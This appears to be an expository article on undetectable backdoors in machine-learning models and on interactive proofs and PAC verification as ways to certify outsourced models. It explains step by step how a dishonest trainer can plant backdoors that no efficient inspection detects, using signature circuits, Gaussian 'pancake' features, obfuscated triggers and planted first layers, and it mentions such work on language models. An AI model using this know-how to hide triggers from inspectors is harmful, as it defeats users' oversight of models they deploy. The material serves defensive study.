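# Interactive proofs and verified training as answers to undetectable backdoors

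## Outsourced training, backdoors and interactive proofs

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets the holder of a secret change the model's output on inputs of their choice. Whoever trains a model can plant one. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that for some kinds of model a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient examination of the finished model will reveal. Many organisations use models that they did not train, so researchers are studying other ways to give them assurance. The user might question the trainer, demand a proof with each answer, check the training run, or clean the model without first looking for a backdoor. Much of this work borrows from the theory of interactive proofs, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s so that a computationally weak party could check the claims of a stronger one that may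 be lying.

### Classifiers and training

Most of the theory concerns classifiers, which are functions that assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories. The simplest kind has two categories, which papers write as 1 and −1. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank whose classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan, and approves or refuses the request. In a neural network the function depends on a long list of numbers called weights, and training is the search for weights that give good answers.

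The usual measure of "good" is statistical. Suppose the bank's cases come from a data distribution, a fixed but unknown probability law over pairs (x, y), where x is an application and y is the right decision. The average error of a classifier h is the probability that h(x) differs from y on a fresh pair. The bank can't compute this probability exactly, but it can estimate it by running h on a thousand cases kept out of training and counting the mistakes. Rare inputs hardly affect the estimate. If a classifier misbehaves on one application in a billion, ten thousand random tests have about one chance in a hundred thousand of including such an application.

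Training a model requires data, an algorithm and random choices. These choices, called the training randomness, typically include the initial weights and the order in which the algorithm goes through the data. Two honest runs of the same algorithm on the same data generally give different weights because their random choices differ. Honest training therefore samples from a distribution over models, so an inspector who receives one model has no single correct output to compare it with.

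Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* gives lack of expertise and lack of computing power as two reasons a company would outsource training. A company without the expertise hands over its data, lets the trainer choose everything else, and tries out the finished network. A company that lacks only the computing power can specify the network and the training procedure, then study the finished network's weights.

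The customer is in a weak position even on accuracy. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, describes a seller who asks a million dollars for a model that scores 80% on validation data. Whether 80% is good depends on what the best available model would score, and the buyer hoped to avoid training one to find out. PAC verification addresses this problem with an interactive check that the model's error is close to the best achievable in a given class, but the check covers only average error.

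### Backdoors, keys and access

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of procedures. The trainer runs the first in place of honest training, and it returns a classifier and a secret backdoor key. The second takes the key and any input x, and returns a slightly different input x′ on which the classifier gives the opposite answer. In the bank's case, the trainer could sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells an applicant how to change the last few digits of the requested amount so that the loan is approved.

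Even without a backdoor, small changes to an input can flip a classifier's output. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. Anyone may be able to find and exploit these, whereas exploiting a backdoor requires the key. A trainer can also plant a backdoor in a model that would otherwise have no adversarial examples.

How hard a backdoor is to find depends on the inspector's access to the model. With query access, also called black-box access, the inspector can only submit inputs and observe outputs. With access to the weights, or white-box access, the inspector has the full description of the model. (Security papers often use these terms for the attacker's access, but here they describe the user's.) Michael Kim, one of the four cryptographers behind the bank example, described to Quanta Magazine a backdoor that is just a separate piece of code attached to the network, with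 an instruction to do something different when the trigger appears. Queries would never expose this backdoor, but someone who opened the file might well notice it.

### When two distributions look the same

Since honest training yields a distribution over models, and so does dishonest training, "undetectable" has to be a statement about two distributions. Take any test that receives a sample and outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is the gap between the probability that it outputs 1 on a sample from the first distribution and the probability that it outputs 1 on a sample from the second:

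| Pr[test(P) = 1] − Pr[test(Q) = 1] |

A test with advantage 0 is useless for separating P from Q, and a test with advantage 1 separates them perfectly.

Two distributions are statistically indistinguishable if every test has a negligible advantage, however long it takes to run. The largest advantage that any test can reach is the statistical distance between the distributions. For a single toss of a fair coin and of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, this distance is 0.01. Computational indistinguishability is a weaker condition, requiring negligible advantage only for efficient tests, those that run in polynomial time. "Negligible" means that as the size n of the problem grows, the advantage eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n.

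Two distributions can be statistically far apart even when no efficient test can distinguish them. A pseudorandom generator that stretches a 128-bit seed into 256 bits can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings. A tester with unlimited time could list them all and recognise a truly random string almost every time, so the statistical distance from true randomness is close to 1. Yet if the generator is good, no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing. Similarly, the weights of a model with a computationally undetectable backdoor may contain evidence of the backdoor that cannot feasibly be extracted.

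### Completeness and soundness

An interactive proof involves a prover, who makes a claim and whom nobody has to trust, and a verifier, who has less computing power and must decide whether to accept. Suppose the claim is that a function f, applied to an input x that both parties hold, gives the value y. The two exchange messages. The verifier's challenges depend on coin tosses, so the prover cannot foresee them, and at the end the verifier accepts or rejects. The definition in Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, a textbook on the subject, has two conditions:

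- **Completeness.** If y = f(x) and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- **Soundness.** If y ≠ f(x), the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever strategy the prover uses.

The thresholds of two thirds and one third are a convention, and repeating the protocol can make the error as small as desired. It is important that soundness covers every prover, whereas completeness covers only the honest one. Soundness holds even against a prover that has unlimited computing power, knows the protocol and has prepared false answers in advance, because the prover still doesn't know the verifier's next coin toss.

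Backdoor detectors rarely come with a guarantee of this sort. Researchers build detectors for the backdoors they know, and attackers then design backdoors that evade them, a cycle Goldwasser and colleagues call a cat-and-mouse game. A sound protocol would end this cycle for the claims it covers, because its guarantee does not depend on anyone having anticipated the attack.

### Checking a matrix product

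The simplest example, a fast way to check a matrix product, was found by Rūsiņš Freivalds in 1977, before the theory of interactive proofs existed. Thaler presents it as a first probabilistic proof system, in which the proof is just the answer. The matrices here are square tables of numbers, and each entry of the product AB comes from multiplying a row of A by a column of B, term by term, and adding the results. The school method takes about n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. The verifier wants to check a claimed product C without doing all that work.

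Freivalds' verifier picks a vector x by setting each entry to 0 or 1 with a fair coin toss. It computes Bx, A(Bx) and Cx, and accepts if A(Bx) = Cx. If C = AB, this equality always holds, so completeness is perfect.

Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A dishonest prover sends a C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), which is wrong in one entry. The verifier has four equally likely choices of x:

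| x | Bx | A(Bx) | Cx | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error survives |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error survives |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | verifier rejects |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | verifier rejects |

The check misses this error half the time, and that is the highest miss rate for a wrong product of any size. The lecture notes *CSE525* (Alexandrova and Lei, 2013) give the argument for arithmetic modulo 2, and it also works for ordinary numbers. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. The check misses the error only if Dx = 0, which requires row i of D times x to be 0. Suppose the coins have been tossed for every entry of x except the j-th. The other terms of the row then add up to a fixed number s, so the total is s if the last coin gives 0 and s + d if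 it gives 1. Since d is nonzero, at most one of these totals is zero, so the last toss exposes the error with probability at least 1/2.

A false product passes 20 independent tests with probability at most 1/2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices with a thousand rows, each test takes about three million multiplications, so all 20 require about 60 million, while recomputing the product takes a billion. If one of the million entries of C is wrong, a spot check that recomputes a single random entry finds the error one time in a million. Testing a classifier on random inputs has the same weakness. Freivalds' check avoids this because every entry of C that is multiplied by a 1 in x contributes to the comparison.

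The prover has to fix its answer before the verifier tosses the coins, because a prover who knew x beforehand could always choose a false C that passes. In the table, the false C passes for x = (1, 0) because the error is in the second column, which that x multiplies by zero.

### Arguments, commitments, zero knowledge and SNARKs

Interactive proofs are sound even against an all-powerful prover, but this limits how short they can be. Many claims rest on a large hidden input, called a witness, and Thaler reports strong evidence that interactive proofs cannot in general handle such claims with communication much shorter than the witness. An argument can get around this limit because it is an interactive proof that is sound only against provers that run in polynomial time. Convincing "proofs" of false claims may exist, but finding one would mean breaking some cryptosystem, so an argument is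 only as good as its cryptographic assumption. Hiding a backdoor rests on assumptions of the same general sort, so the attacker relies on cryptography as well as the defender.

A commitment is a short message that fixes hidden data so that its owner cannot later change them. Thaler compares it to a locked box that the verifier holds but cannot see inside (hiding), while the prover keeps the key but can no longer swap the contents (binding). A common way to commit to a long file is a Merkle tree. The prover hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left, and publishes that value. To prove what one entry out of a million contains, the prover reveals that entry and about 20 hash values. A trainer could commit to a data set in this way before learning which records the verifier will ask about.

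A protocol is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it beyond the truth of the claim. For example, suppose a prover claims that no relabelling of the points in one graph (a network of points and lines) turns it into another. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its labels and asks which one it was. If the claim is true, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If it is false, the prover can only guess, because the shuffled graph could equally have come from either, and the chance of guessing correctly in 20 rounds is about one in a million. A verifier who follows the rules learns nothing from the correct answers because it already knows which graphs it picked. Formally, an efficient simulator with no access to the prover must be able to produce transcripts that are indistinguishable from real ones. Zero-knowledge protocols appeal to trainers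 because they might make it possible to prove something about a model while keeping the weights and the data private.

A transcript of such a conversation convinces only the person who tossed the coins, because anyone else may suspect that the two parties arranged the challenges. A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) replaces the conversation with a single short proof, often one that anyone can check, that the prover knows a suitable witness. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art Report*, a survey of verifiable computation, describe a standard recipe in which the prover commits to a long proof with a Merkle tree, then derives the verifier's challenges by hashing its own messages, so that it cannot choose them freely. Thaler gives the example of a hospital that publishes a hash of its patient database and later proves that it ran a specific analysis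 on exactly those records. Replacing the analysis with a training algorithm gives a proof of training, which is evidence that a given model came from running a declared algorithm on declared data.

### From matrix products to models

Freivalds' verifier checks whether AB = C, and the prover doesn't choose A or B. A loan classifier has no such equation to check, since nobody has a formula for the right decision on every application. A training run does have one, because the data, the algorithm and the random choices together determine the model. But Woodcock and colleagues distinguish verifiable computation, which establishes that the prover carried out a given computation faithfully, from program verification, a different field that deals with whether that computation was the right one to run. A trainer who chooses some of the inputs might run the declared algorithm perfectly, prove it, and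 still deliver a model with a backdoor.

A user who cannot find a backdoor by inspecting the model can try interacting with the trainer or controlling how the training happens. Can either approach assure the user that the model has no backdoor?

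## What the undetectability theorems rule out

If inspecting the finished model were enough, a user would have no reason to question the trainer or supervise the training. The evidence that inspection can fail comes from a small group of theorems. The scope of each theorem depends on the training method and the kind of test it covers.

### Train, Backdoor and Activate

Goldwasser and colleagues write their definition of a backdoor in terms of three algorithms. In the bank example, Train is the honest procedure that the bank ordered, and it returns a classifier h. The dishonest provider, "Snoogle", instead runs Backdoor, which returns a classifier h̃ and a key bk. For each customer who pays for profile-cleaning, Snoogle runs Activate on the application x and the key, and obtains an application x′ such that

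‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The first condition limits the size of the change, and the second says that the decision flips.

The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, the classifiers produced by Backdoor and Train are computationally indistinguishable. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests with query access, and white-box undetectable if it holds for tests that read the weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger, because a tester with the whole model can also run any query on it.

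An undetectable backdoor has to leave the model's accuracy almost unchanged, since otherwise the bank could find it by measuring accuracy. The inputs that trigger it must therefore be extremely rare in the bank's data.

Suppose researchers invent a training algorithm whose classifiers have no adversarial examples. If that algorithm has an undetectable backdoor, Snoogle can produce a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and by definition no efficient test can distinguish it from a robust one. So for that algorithm, nobody could efficiently certify robustness by examining the finished model.

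### A signature check that queries cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a crude version of their first construction. Snoogle divides the coordinates of the input into n groups, where n might be 2,048 and the input is much longer. It picks a secret bit for each group and adds a small circuit to the network. The circuit counts the non-negative coordinates in each group and checks whether the parity of that count matches the group's secret bit. An input chosen without knowledge of the secret passes all n checks with probability 2^−n, but Snoogle can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one coordinate per group. One extra coordinate determines which answer the network gives. This version is weak because anyone who reads the weights learns the secret, and a large enough set of backdoored inputs also reveals it.

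A digital signature scheme removes this weakness. It consists of three algorithms. Gen produces a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk, Sign uses sk to compute a signature on a message, and Verify uses vk to check the signature. Without sk, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their choice. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Snoogle uses the scheme as follows:

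1. It trains an honest classifier h, runs Gen, and keeps sk.
2. It treats every input as having three parts (w, y, σ). Here w is the bulk of the application, y is a single bit, and σ is a string as long as a signature. The last two can sit in digits that nobody cares about.
3. It delivers a classifier h̃ that first runs Verify with vk. If σ is a valid signature on (w, y), then h̃ outputs (−1)^y. Otherwise it outputs h(x).
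4. To activate the backdoor, Snoogle picks the y it wants, signs (w, y) with sk, and writes the signature in place of σ. If signatures are n bits long, this changes at most n + 1 bits.

The classifiers h and h̃ differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input would have forged a signature. Reading the weights doesn't help, because they contain only the verification key vk, which can't produce signatures. Seeing backdoored applications doesn't help either, since each signature is valid only for its own application. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

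The construction works for any model, but it is not white-box undetectable. A tester with the weights can't trigger the backdoor but may well notice the signature-checking circuit. Choi and Wu (2026) make this point in *Backdoors in ML Models*, their notes on a lecture by Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-developed the construction. They also suggest a simple defence. If the signature sits in the last coordinates of the input, the user can overwrite them with random values before running the model. This requires knowing where the signature is, and Snoogle can put it elsewhere. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the check can be written as a four-layer network based on lattice problems, which would look more natural inside a larger network, but they do not prove that it is hidden.

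### Random features that hide a direction

Their second construction is white-box undetectable. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which trains a network with one hidden layer. For inputs with d coordinates, each hidden unit i gets a random vector gᵢ, whose d entries come from the standard normal distribution, and a random shift bᵢ between 0 and 1. It computes the feature

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

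where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The network outputs the sign of w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x). Training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ and leaves the random vectors as they are.

Snoogle chooses the key bk first. It then draws each gᵢ from a distribution that looks normal, except that ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is always very close to a whole number plus one half. After that it trains the output weights honestly on the honest data. To activate the backdoor, it adds bk to the input. Every cosine moves forward by some number of full turns plus half a turn, which reverses its sign. For example, if ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ = 0.1, the feature is cos 36°, about 0.81. If ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ = 3.5, adding the key gives 3.6 turns, and the feature becomes cos 216°, about −0.81. Since all the features change sign, so does their weighted sum, and the decision flips. (The proof assumes that the sum was not extremely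 close to zero to begin with.)

The key can be fairly small. For an input with a million coordinates, one choice of parameters in the theorem gives a key of length about 63 that changes at most 1,000 of them.

The vectors from Snoogle's distribution lie on thin, evenly spaced layers perpendicular to the secret direction, so cryptographers call it the "Gaussian pancakes" distribution. Distinguishing it from a normal distribution without knowing the direction is as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on these problems being hard.

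The proof shows that any successful inspector could be used to solve the lattice problem. Suppose someone has a list of vectors and wants to know whether they came from a normal distribution or a pancake distribution. They can use the vectors as the hidden layer, train the output weights in the usual way, and give the finished model to the inspector. If the inspector can tell backdoored models from clean ones, its verdict also reveals which distribution the vectors came from. Since the training is efficient, an efficient inspector would break the lattice assumption. This holds even if the inspector also has the training data and the random choices that Snoogle says it made.

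Snoogle has followed the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, so it could give the bank a valid cryptographic proof that it did. The bank would find nothing wrong from the proof unless it also covered how Snoogle drew the random vectors.

Unlike the signature backdoor, this backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to obtain the key. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar white-box result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Their proof assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a hidden direction with few nonzero entries in noisy data, is hard.

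### Networks that everyone obfuscates

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) achieves white-box undetectability for networks trained by any method, provided that the trainer obfuscates them afterwards. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program without changing what it computes. If two equally large programs compute the same function, no efficient test can distinguish their rewritten versions. The honest trainer turns the finished network into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and turns it back into a network. The dishonest trainer adds a trigger before the obfuscation. The trigger applies a pseudorandom generator to some low-order bits of the input and fires only if the result matches a stored string and the input also carries a valid signature. If the stored string were truly random,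 almost certainly no input could match it, so the circuit would compute the honest function and obfuscation would hide the difference. The string actually comes from the trainer's secret seed, but no efficient test can distinguish it from a random one. This construction requires the honest models to be unnatural too. A trainer might obfuscate its models to protect trade secrets or training data, but a buyer who expects ordinary weights would probably notice a network built from an obfuscated circuit. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) also describes this kind of obfuscation as still impractical.

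### A planted weakness that honest models share

All of these constructions rely on limits to the tester's computing power. With unlimited time, a tester could find the secret direction in the pancake network. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, published in July, prove a result that holds against testers with unlimited computing power as well. It covers deep networks that meet three constraints:

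- The first layer multiplies the input by an m × n matrix A, whose entries are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The number of outputs m is much smaller than the number of inputs n, and training leaves the matrix frozen.
- The remaining layers form a function g that is bi-Lipschitz, which means that it can stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by factors within fixed positive limits. The ratio of the upper limit to the lower one is called the distortion.
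- The inputs are lists of whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Random compressing matrices are a common way to shrink data because they roughly preserve distances. The second constraint, that no later layer may compress its input, is more restrictive. An ordinary classifier with ten outputs would usually violate it.

This backdoor makes different inputs collide, whereas the 2022 constructions change the decision on similar inputs. The key is a vector z with n entries, each 1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. Adding a typical vector of 1s and −1s to an input would change each of the m first-layer values by about √n. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the network gives nearly the same output on x + z as on x, for every input x. Such collisions could cause false or missed matches in a system that recognises things by comparing network outputs.

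Finding the key z for a given matrix A is hard, but producing A and z together is easy. The trainer picks z at random and draws each row of A from the normal distribution, restricted to rows whose inner product with z is at most κ√n in absolute value. The tolerance κ is tiny, of order 2^(−n/m). The trainer carries out the rest of the training honestly.

An honest matrix usually has such vectors too. There are 2^n candidates for z, and each satisfies the condition on all m rows with probability roughly κ^m. The expected number of solutions is therefore around 1 when κ is about 2^(−n/m), and a slightly larger κ makes it large. Let N(A) be the number of solutions for a matrix A. The dishonest procedure produces A with its honest probability density multiplied by N(A), up to a constant, because it can produce a matrix with more solutions in more ways. If N(A) were the same for all matrices, the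 two distributions would be identical. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that N(A) varies little, and derive from this that the statistical distance between honest and backdoored models is of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor.

They also give a simple test that achieves about this advantage by adding up the squares of all the entries of A. When A is generated honestly, this sum averages mn. Planting the key nearly removes one direction from each row and so lowers the average by about m, while the sum typically varies by about √(2mn). With n = 10,000 and m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.1, so the test does only a little better than guessing. The advantage is still not negligible in the cryptographic sense, since it shrinks only like an inverse power of n, so "statistically undetectable" has a weaker meaning here than in the usual definition. A client with roughly n/m independently produced models from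 the same trainer, 100 in this example, could combine the small differences into a useful test.

To measure what the key is worth, Bogdanov and colleagues define the backdoor's strength. They take the smallest output difference that an efficient attacker without the key could achieve between two distinct inputs, and divide it by the difference that the key guarantees. A strength above 1 means that the key gives its holder a real advantage. Under standard lattice assumptions the strength is at least about

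2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × distortion),

ignoring constants and smaller factors. In the example, 2^(n/m) is about 10^30 and √(nm) is 1,000. More compression makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect.

The random Fourier features backdoor of 2022 has a strength below 1 by this kind of comparison, because an attacker without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides. Bogdanov and colleagues credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The 2022 proof that inspectors can't detect the backdoor still holds, but the bank would be as vulnerable to strangers as to Snoogle.

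The experiments in the 2026 paper are small. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing, to turn each picture into a list of numbers that captures its content. A simple classifier applied to these lists was right about 89% of the time. The list for a backdoored picture of an ankle boot was much closer to the original's list than the list for another ankle boot was. But the frozen layer had only 784 inputs and 256 outputs. The theorem guarantees very little at that size, since 2^(784/256) is only about 8 and √(m/n) is about 0.57.

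In a separate test with n = 100 and m = 10, the planted key reduced the length of Az to 1.6 × 10^−10, while the best of three algorithms that searched without the key reached 0.03. The trainer had chosen κ near 10^−9, far below the 10^−3 or so expected in an honest matrix of this size, so a tester with unlimited computing power could recognise the planting. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient testers could not, but they leave the question open. They also found that a standard lattice algorithm recovers the key from small matrices if the trainer makes κ too small.

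Within the range that the theorem covers, there is almost nothing in the model for an inspector to find. An honest network contains the same kind of colliding inputs, but under the lattice assumption nobody can find them. The difference is that the trainer of a backdoored network knows a z that produces them. Even an inspector who could list every z that works would learn almost nothing about whether the trainer already had one. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could also use z honestly, by revealing it later to prove authorship of the model. Anyone could check the claim by running the model on the zero vector and z.

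### How far the theorems reach

| Construction | Honest models it imitates | Tests it defeats | What the key does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any | Efficient tests that use only queries | Sets the output |
| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Networks with one hidden layer of untrained random features | Efficient tests that read the weights | Flips the output |
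| Obfuscated trigger (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Networks trained by any method and then obfuscated | Efficient tests that read the weights | Sets the output |
| Planted first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks that meet the three constraints | All tests, up to an advantage of about √(m/n) | Makes different inputs collide |

For the models in the second column, the theorems rule out any test covered by the third column that sorts finished models into clean and backdoored ones, including tests not yet invented.

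The theorems do not show that a trainer can hide a backdoor in every deployed model. Goldwasser and colleagues write that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions, but their proofs support a narrower claim when the inspector can read the weights. Choudhary and colleagues point out that the 2022 white-box results cover only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution. The inspector therefore knows exactly what an honestly trained model should look like, and the attacker knows what to imitate. In practice, training usually changes the random starting weights in every layer, which is why Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept.

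Researchers are trying to close this gap. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Choudhary and colleagues use sparse PCA to hide backdoors in already-trained image classifiers from efficient tests. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) plant backdoors in the internal representations of modern image classifiers. Their evidence that these backdoors survive defences is experimental. The paper also describes a backdoor for language models that no efficient tester can trigger, even with access to the weights, although it is not fully white-box undetectable.

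Detectors also remain useful against cruder attacks. Planting a backdoor by corrupting the training data tends to leave statistical traces in the model, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that such backdoors would usually not meet their definition of undetectable. They also discuss remedies that do not depend on detection, but leave open how much protection a user gets from verifying the training run and the source of its randomness, training the delivered model a little further, or adding random noise to its inputs.

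## Certifying a model's accuracy by questioning its trainer

A user who cannot rule out a backdoor by inspection can ask the trainer to justify the model. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues formalised this idea as PAC verification in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020). PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard mathematical model of learning. The trainer, as prover, claims that its model is nearly as accurate as the best in an agreed class. The user, as verifier, has some labelled cases of its own, but too few to train a good model.

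### Close to the best in the class

Let H be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. Let D be the data distribution, which both parties can sample but neither knows. Write L(h) for the average error of a model h, and L(H) for the lowest average error that models in H can reach. The model h is ε-good if

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.

At the end of the conversation the verifier either outputs a model or rejects. A protocol PAC-verifies H if it meets two conditions for every positive ε and δ and every distribution in an agreed family:

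- **Completeness.** If the prover follows the protocol, the verifier outputs an ε-good model with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Soundness.** Whatever the prover does, and however much computing power it has, the verifier outputs a model that is not ε-good with probability at most δ.

If the bank chooses ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, and the best model in the class errs on 15% of applications, the bank has at most a 1% chance of accepting a trainer's model that errs on 20%. The definition also requires the verifier and the honest prover to run in polynomial time. Some protocols give only a weaker guarantee, such as L(h) ≤ 2L(H) + ε.

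The bank can estimate L(h) on its own from about 1/ε² labelled cases, ignoring constants, however large the class is. Comparing L(h) with L(H) is the hard part, as with the model for sale at 80% accuracy, because L(H) depends on every model in the class, including those nobody has trained. If the bank knew some model in the class made no mistakes, L(H) would be zero and ordinary testing would be enough.

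Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, describe how a dishonest prover could exploit this gap. Data attribution gives each training example a score for its influence on a model, and a company might use the scores to decide how much to pay the people who supplied the data. The company could then halve its payments by halving every score. The halved scores predict the model's behaviour less well, with a mean squared error of 0.22 in the paper's example, but a verifier that measures this error has no reason to object unless it knows that the best scores would reach 0.022. Karchmer and colleagues adapt PAC verification to check how far the scores are from the best ones. The number of models their verifier has to retrain grows as 1/ε² and does not depend on the size of the data set.

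PAC verification checks how accurate a model is, regardless of how it was trained. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues point out that a trainer can run the declared algorithm faithfully and still produce a poor model, so proving that the algorithm was run would not show that the model is accurate.

### Evidence that no model does better

For simple classes the prover can give direct evidence about L(H). Suppose every model in the class approves applicants whose income is above some threshold and refuses everyone else. The trainer points to two groups: applicants with incomes below £30,000 who deserve approval, and applicants with incomes above £40,000 who deserve refusal. A threshold that approves anyone in the first group also approves everyone in the second, so every threshold gets at least one whole group wrong. If each group makes up 10% of cases, every threshold has an error of at least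 10%. The bank can check the size of both groups on its own sample.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues call this a certificate of loss. It can understate the best error by a factor of two, so the protocol gives the weaker guarantee with 2L(H). For a single threshold, verification doesn't save the bank any examples, because learning the threshold takes just as few. For a model made of d thresholds, each on its own stretch of the line, the bank needs about √d examples to verify the model, compared with about d to learn it.

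### A protocol for Fourier-sparse functions

A verifier can make up for a weaker kind of access to data by having a longer conversation with the prover. In this protocol, the inputs are n-bit strings, all equally likely, and an unknown function f labels each one 1 or −1. The verifier sees only random labelled examples, while the prover can get the label of any input it chooses.

The protocol works with parity functions. For a set T of bit positions, the parity χ_T(x) is 1 if an even number of the bits in T are 1, and −1 otherwise. Every function f is a weighted sum of parities,

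f(x) = Σ f̂(T) χ_T(x),

where the sum runs over all 2^n sets T. The weight f̂(T), called a Fourier coefficient, is the average of f(x)χ_T(x). A coefficient of 0.2 means that f agrees with that parity on 60% of inputs. A function is t-sparse if at most t of its coefficients are nonzero, and the models in the class H are the t-sparse functions.

To approximate f well enough, the verifier needs only the heavy coefficients, those of size at least τ = ε/(4t). There are at most 1/τ² of them, because the squares of all the coefficients add up to 1. Estimating any one coefficient is easy, since the verifier can average f(x)χ_T(x) over its random examples. But for n = 50 there are more than 10^15 coefficients, and under a widely held assumption no efficient algorithm can find the heavy ones from random examples alone. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm of 1989 can find them if it may ask for the labels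 of inputs of its choice. The verifier runs this algorithm, has the prover answer the queries, and hides among them some whose answers it already knows:

1. The verifier draws m labelled examples, where m is about log₂(40n/τ⁴). It secretly picks one of the n bit positions, i\*, and flips that bit in every example.
2. It considers all the strings that it can make by adding flipped examples together, bit by bit modulo 2. There are usually 2^m of them. It sends the prover a random basis, a short list from which the prover can rebuild the whole set without learning which strings the verifier started from.
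3. For every string in the set and every position i, the prover flips bit i and reports the label of the result. This takes n × 2^m answers.
4. Flipping bit i\* in a flipped example restores the original, so the answers include the labels of all m original examples. The verifier compares these with the labels it already has and rejects if any of them differ.
5. The verifier uses the answers to look for heavy sets T. It tries every possible list of values that a parity could take on the basis strings, and each list determines the parity's value on the whole set. Flipping bit i changes the parity exactly when i belongs to T. Since f agrees with a heavy parity on more than half of all inputs, a majority vote over the set reveals whether i is in T. (For a negative coefficient, the same method works with the answers reversed.)
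6. After many rounds with fresh examples, the verifier estimates the coefficient of every candidate set from its own random examples and outputs the weighted sum of those parities.

For example, if the verifier knows the label of 0110 and i\* is the third position, it starts from 0100. The prover has to report the labels of 1100, 0000, 0110 and 0101, and doesn't know that the verifier can check one of them.

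A dishonest prover gains nothing by adding useless sets to the list, because the verifier will measure their coefficients as close to zero. The prover has to hide a heavy set, and to do so reliably it must answer falsely on more than a fraction τ/4 of the strings for some position i. The verifier has chosen that position as i\* with probability 1/n. If it has, its known examples expose a false answer with probability at least τ/4, since the prover can't tell them from the other strings. Each round therefore catches the prover with probability at least τ/(4n), and about (4n/τ) log(1/δ) rounds reduce its chance of success to δ.

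The protocol runs in polynomial time, but it is far from practical. With n = 50 and τ = 0.1, each round uses 25 examples and requires about 1.7 billion answers from the prover. The guaranteed chance of catching a cheating prover in one round is only 1 in 2,000, so the verifier needs thousands of rounds.

Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, reduced the verifier's work. In their protocol for finding the t heaviest coefficients, the number of random examples the verifier needs depends on t and the accuracy but no longer on n. In their protocol for functions that depend on only k of the n bits, the verifier needs about 2^k examples, regardless of n. Another protocol covers AC⁰[2], the functions that shallow circuits with parity gates can compute. Nobody knows how to learn this class efficiently from random examples, even when some function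 in it fits the labels perfectly. This protocol's guarantee is looser, since the error can exceed the best possible by a factor that grows slowly with n.

### How much data verification can save

The standard measure of a class's size is its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs on which the models in the class can produce every possible pattern of labels. Learning a class to within ε of its best model takes about d/ε² random examples.

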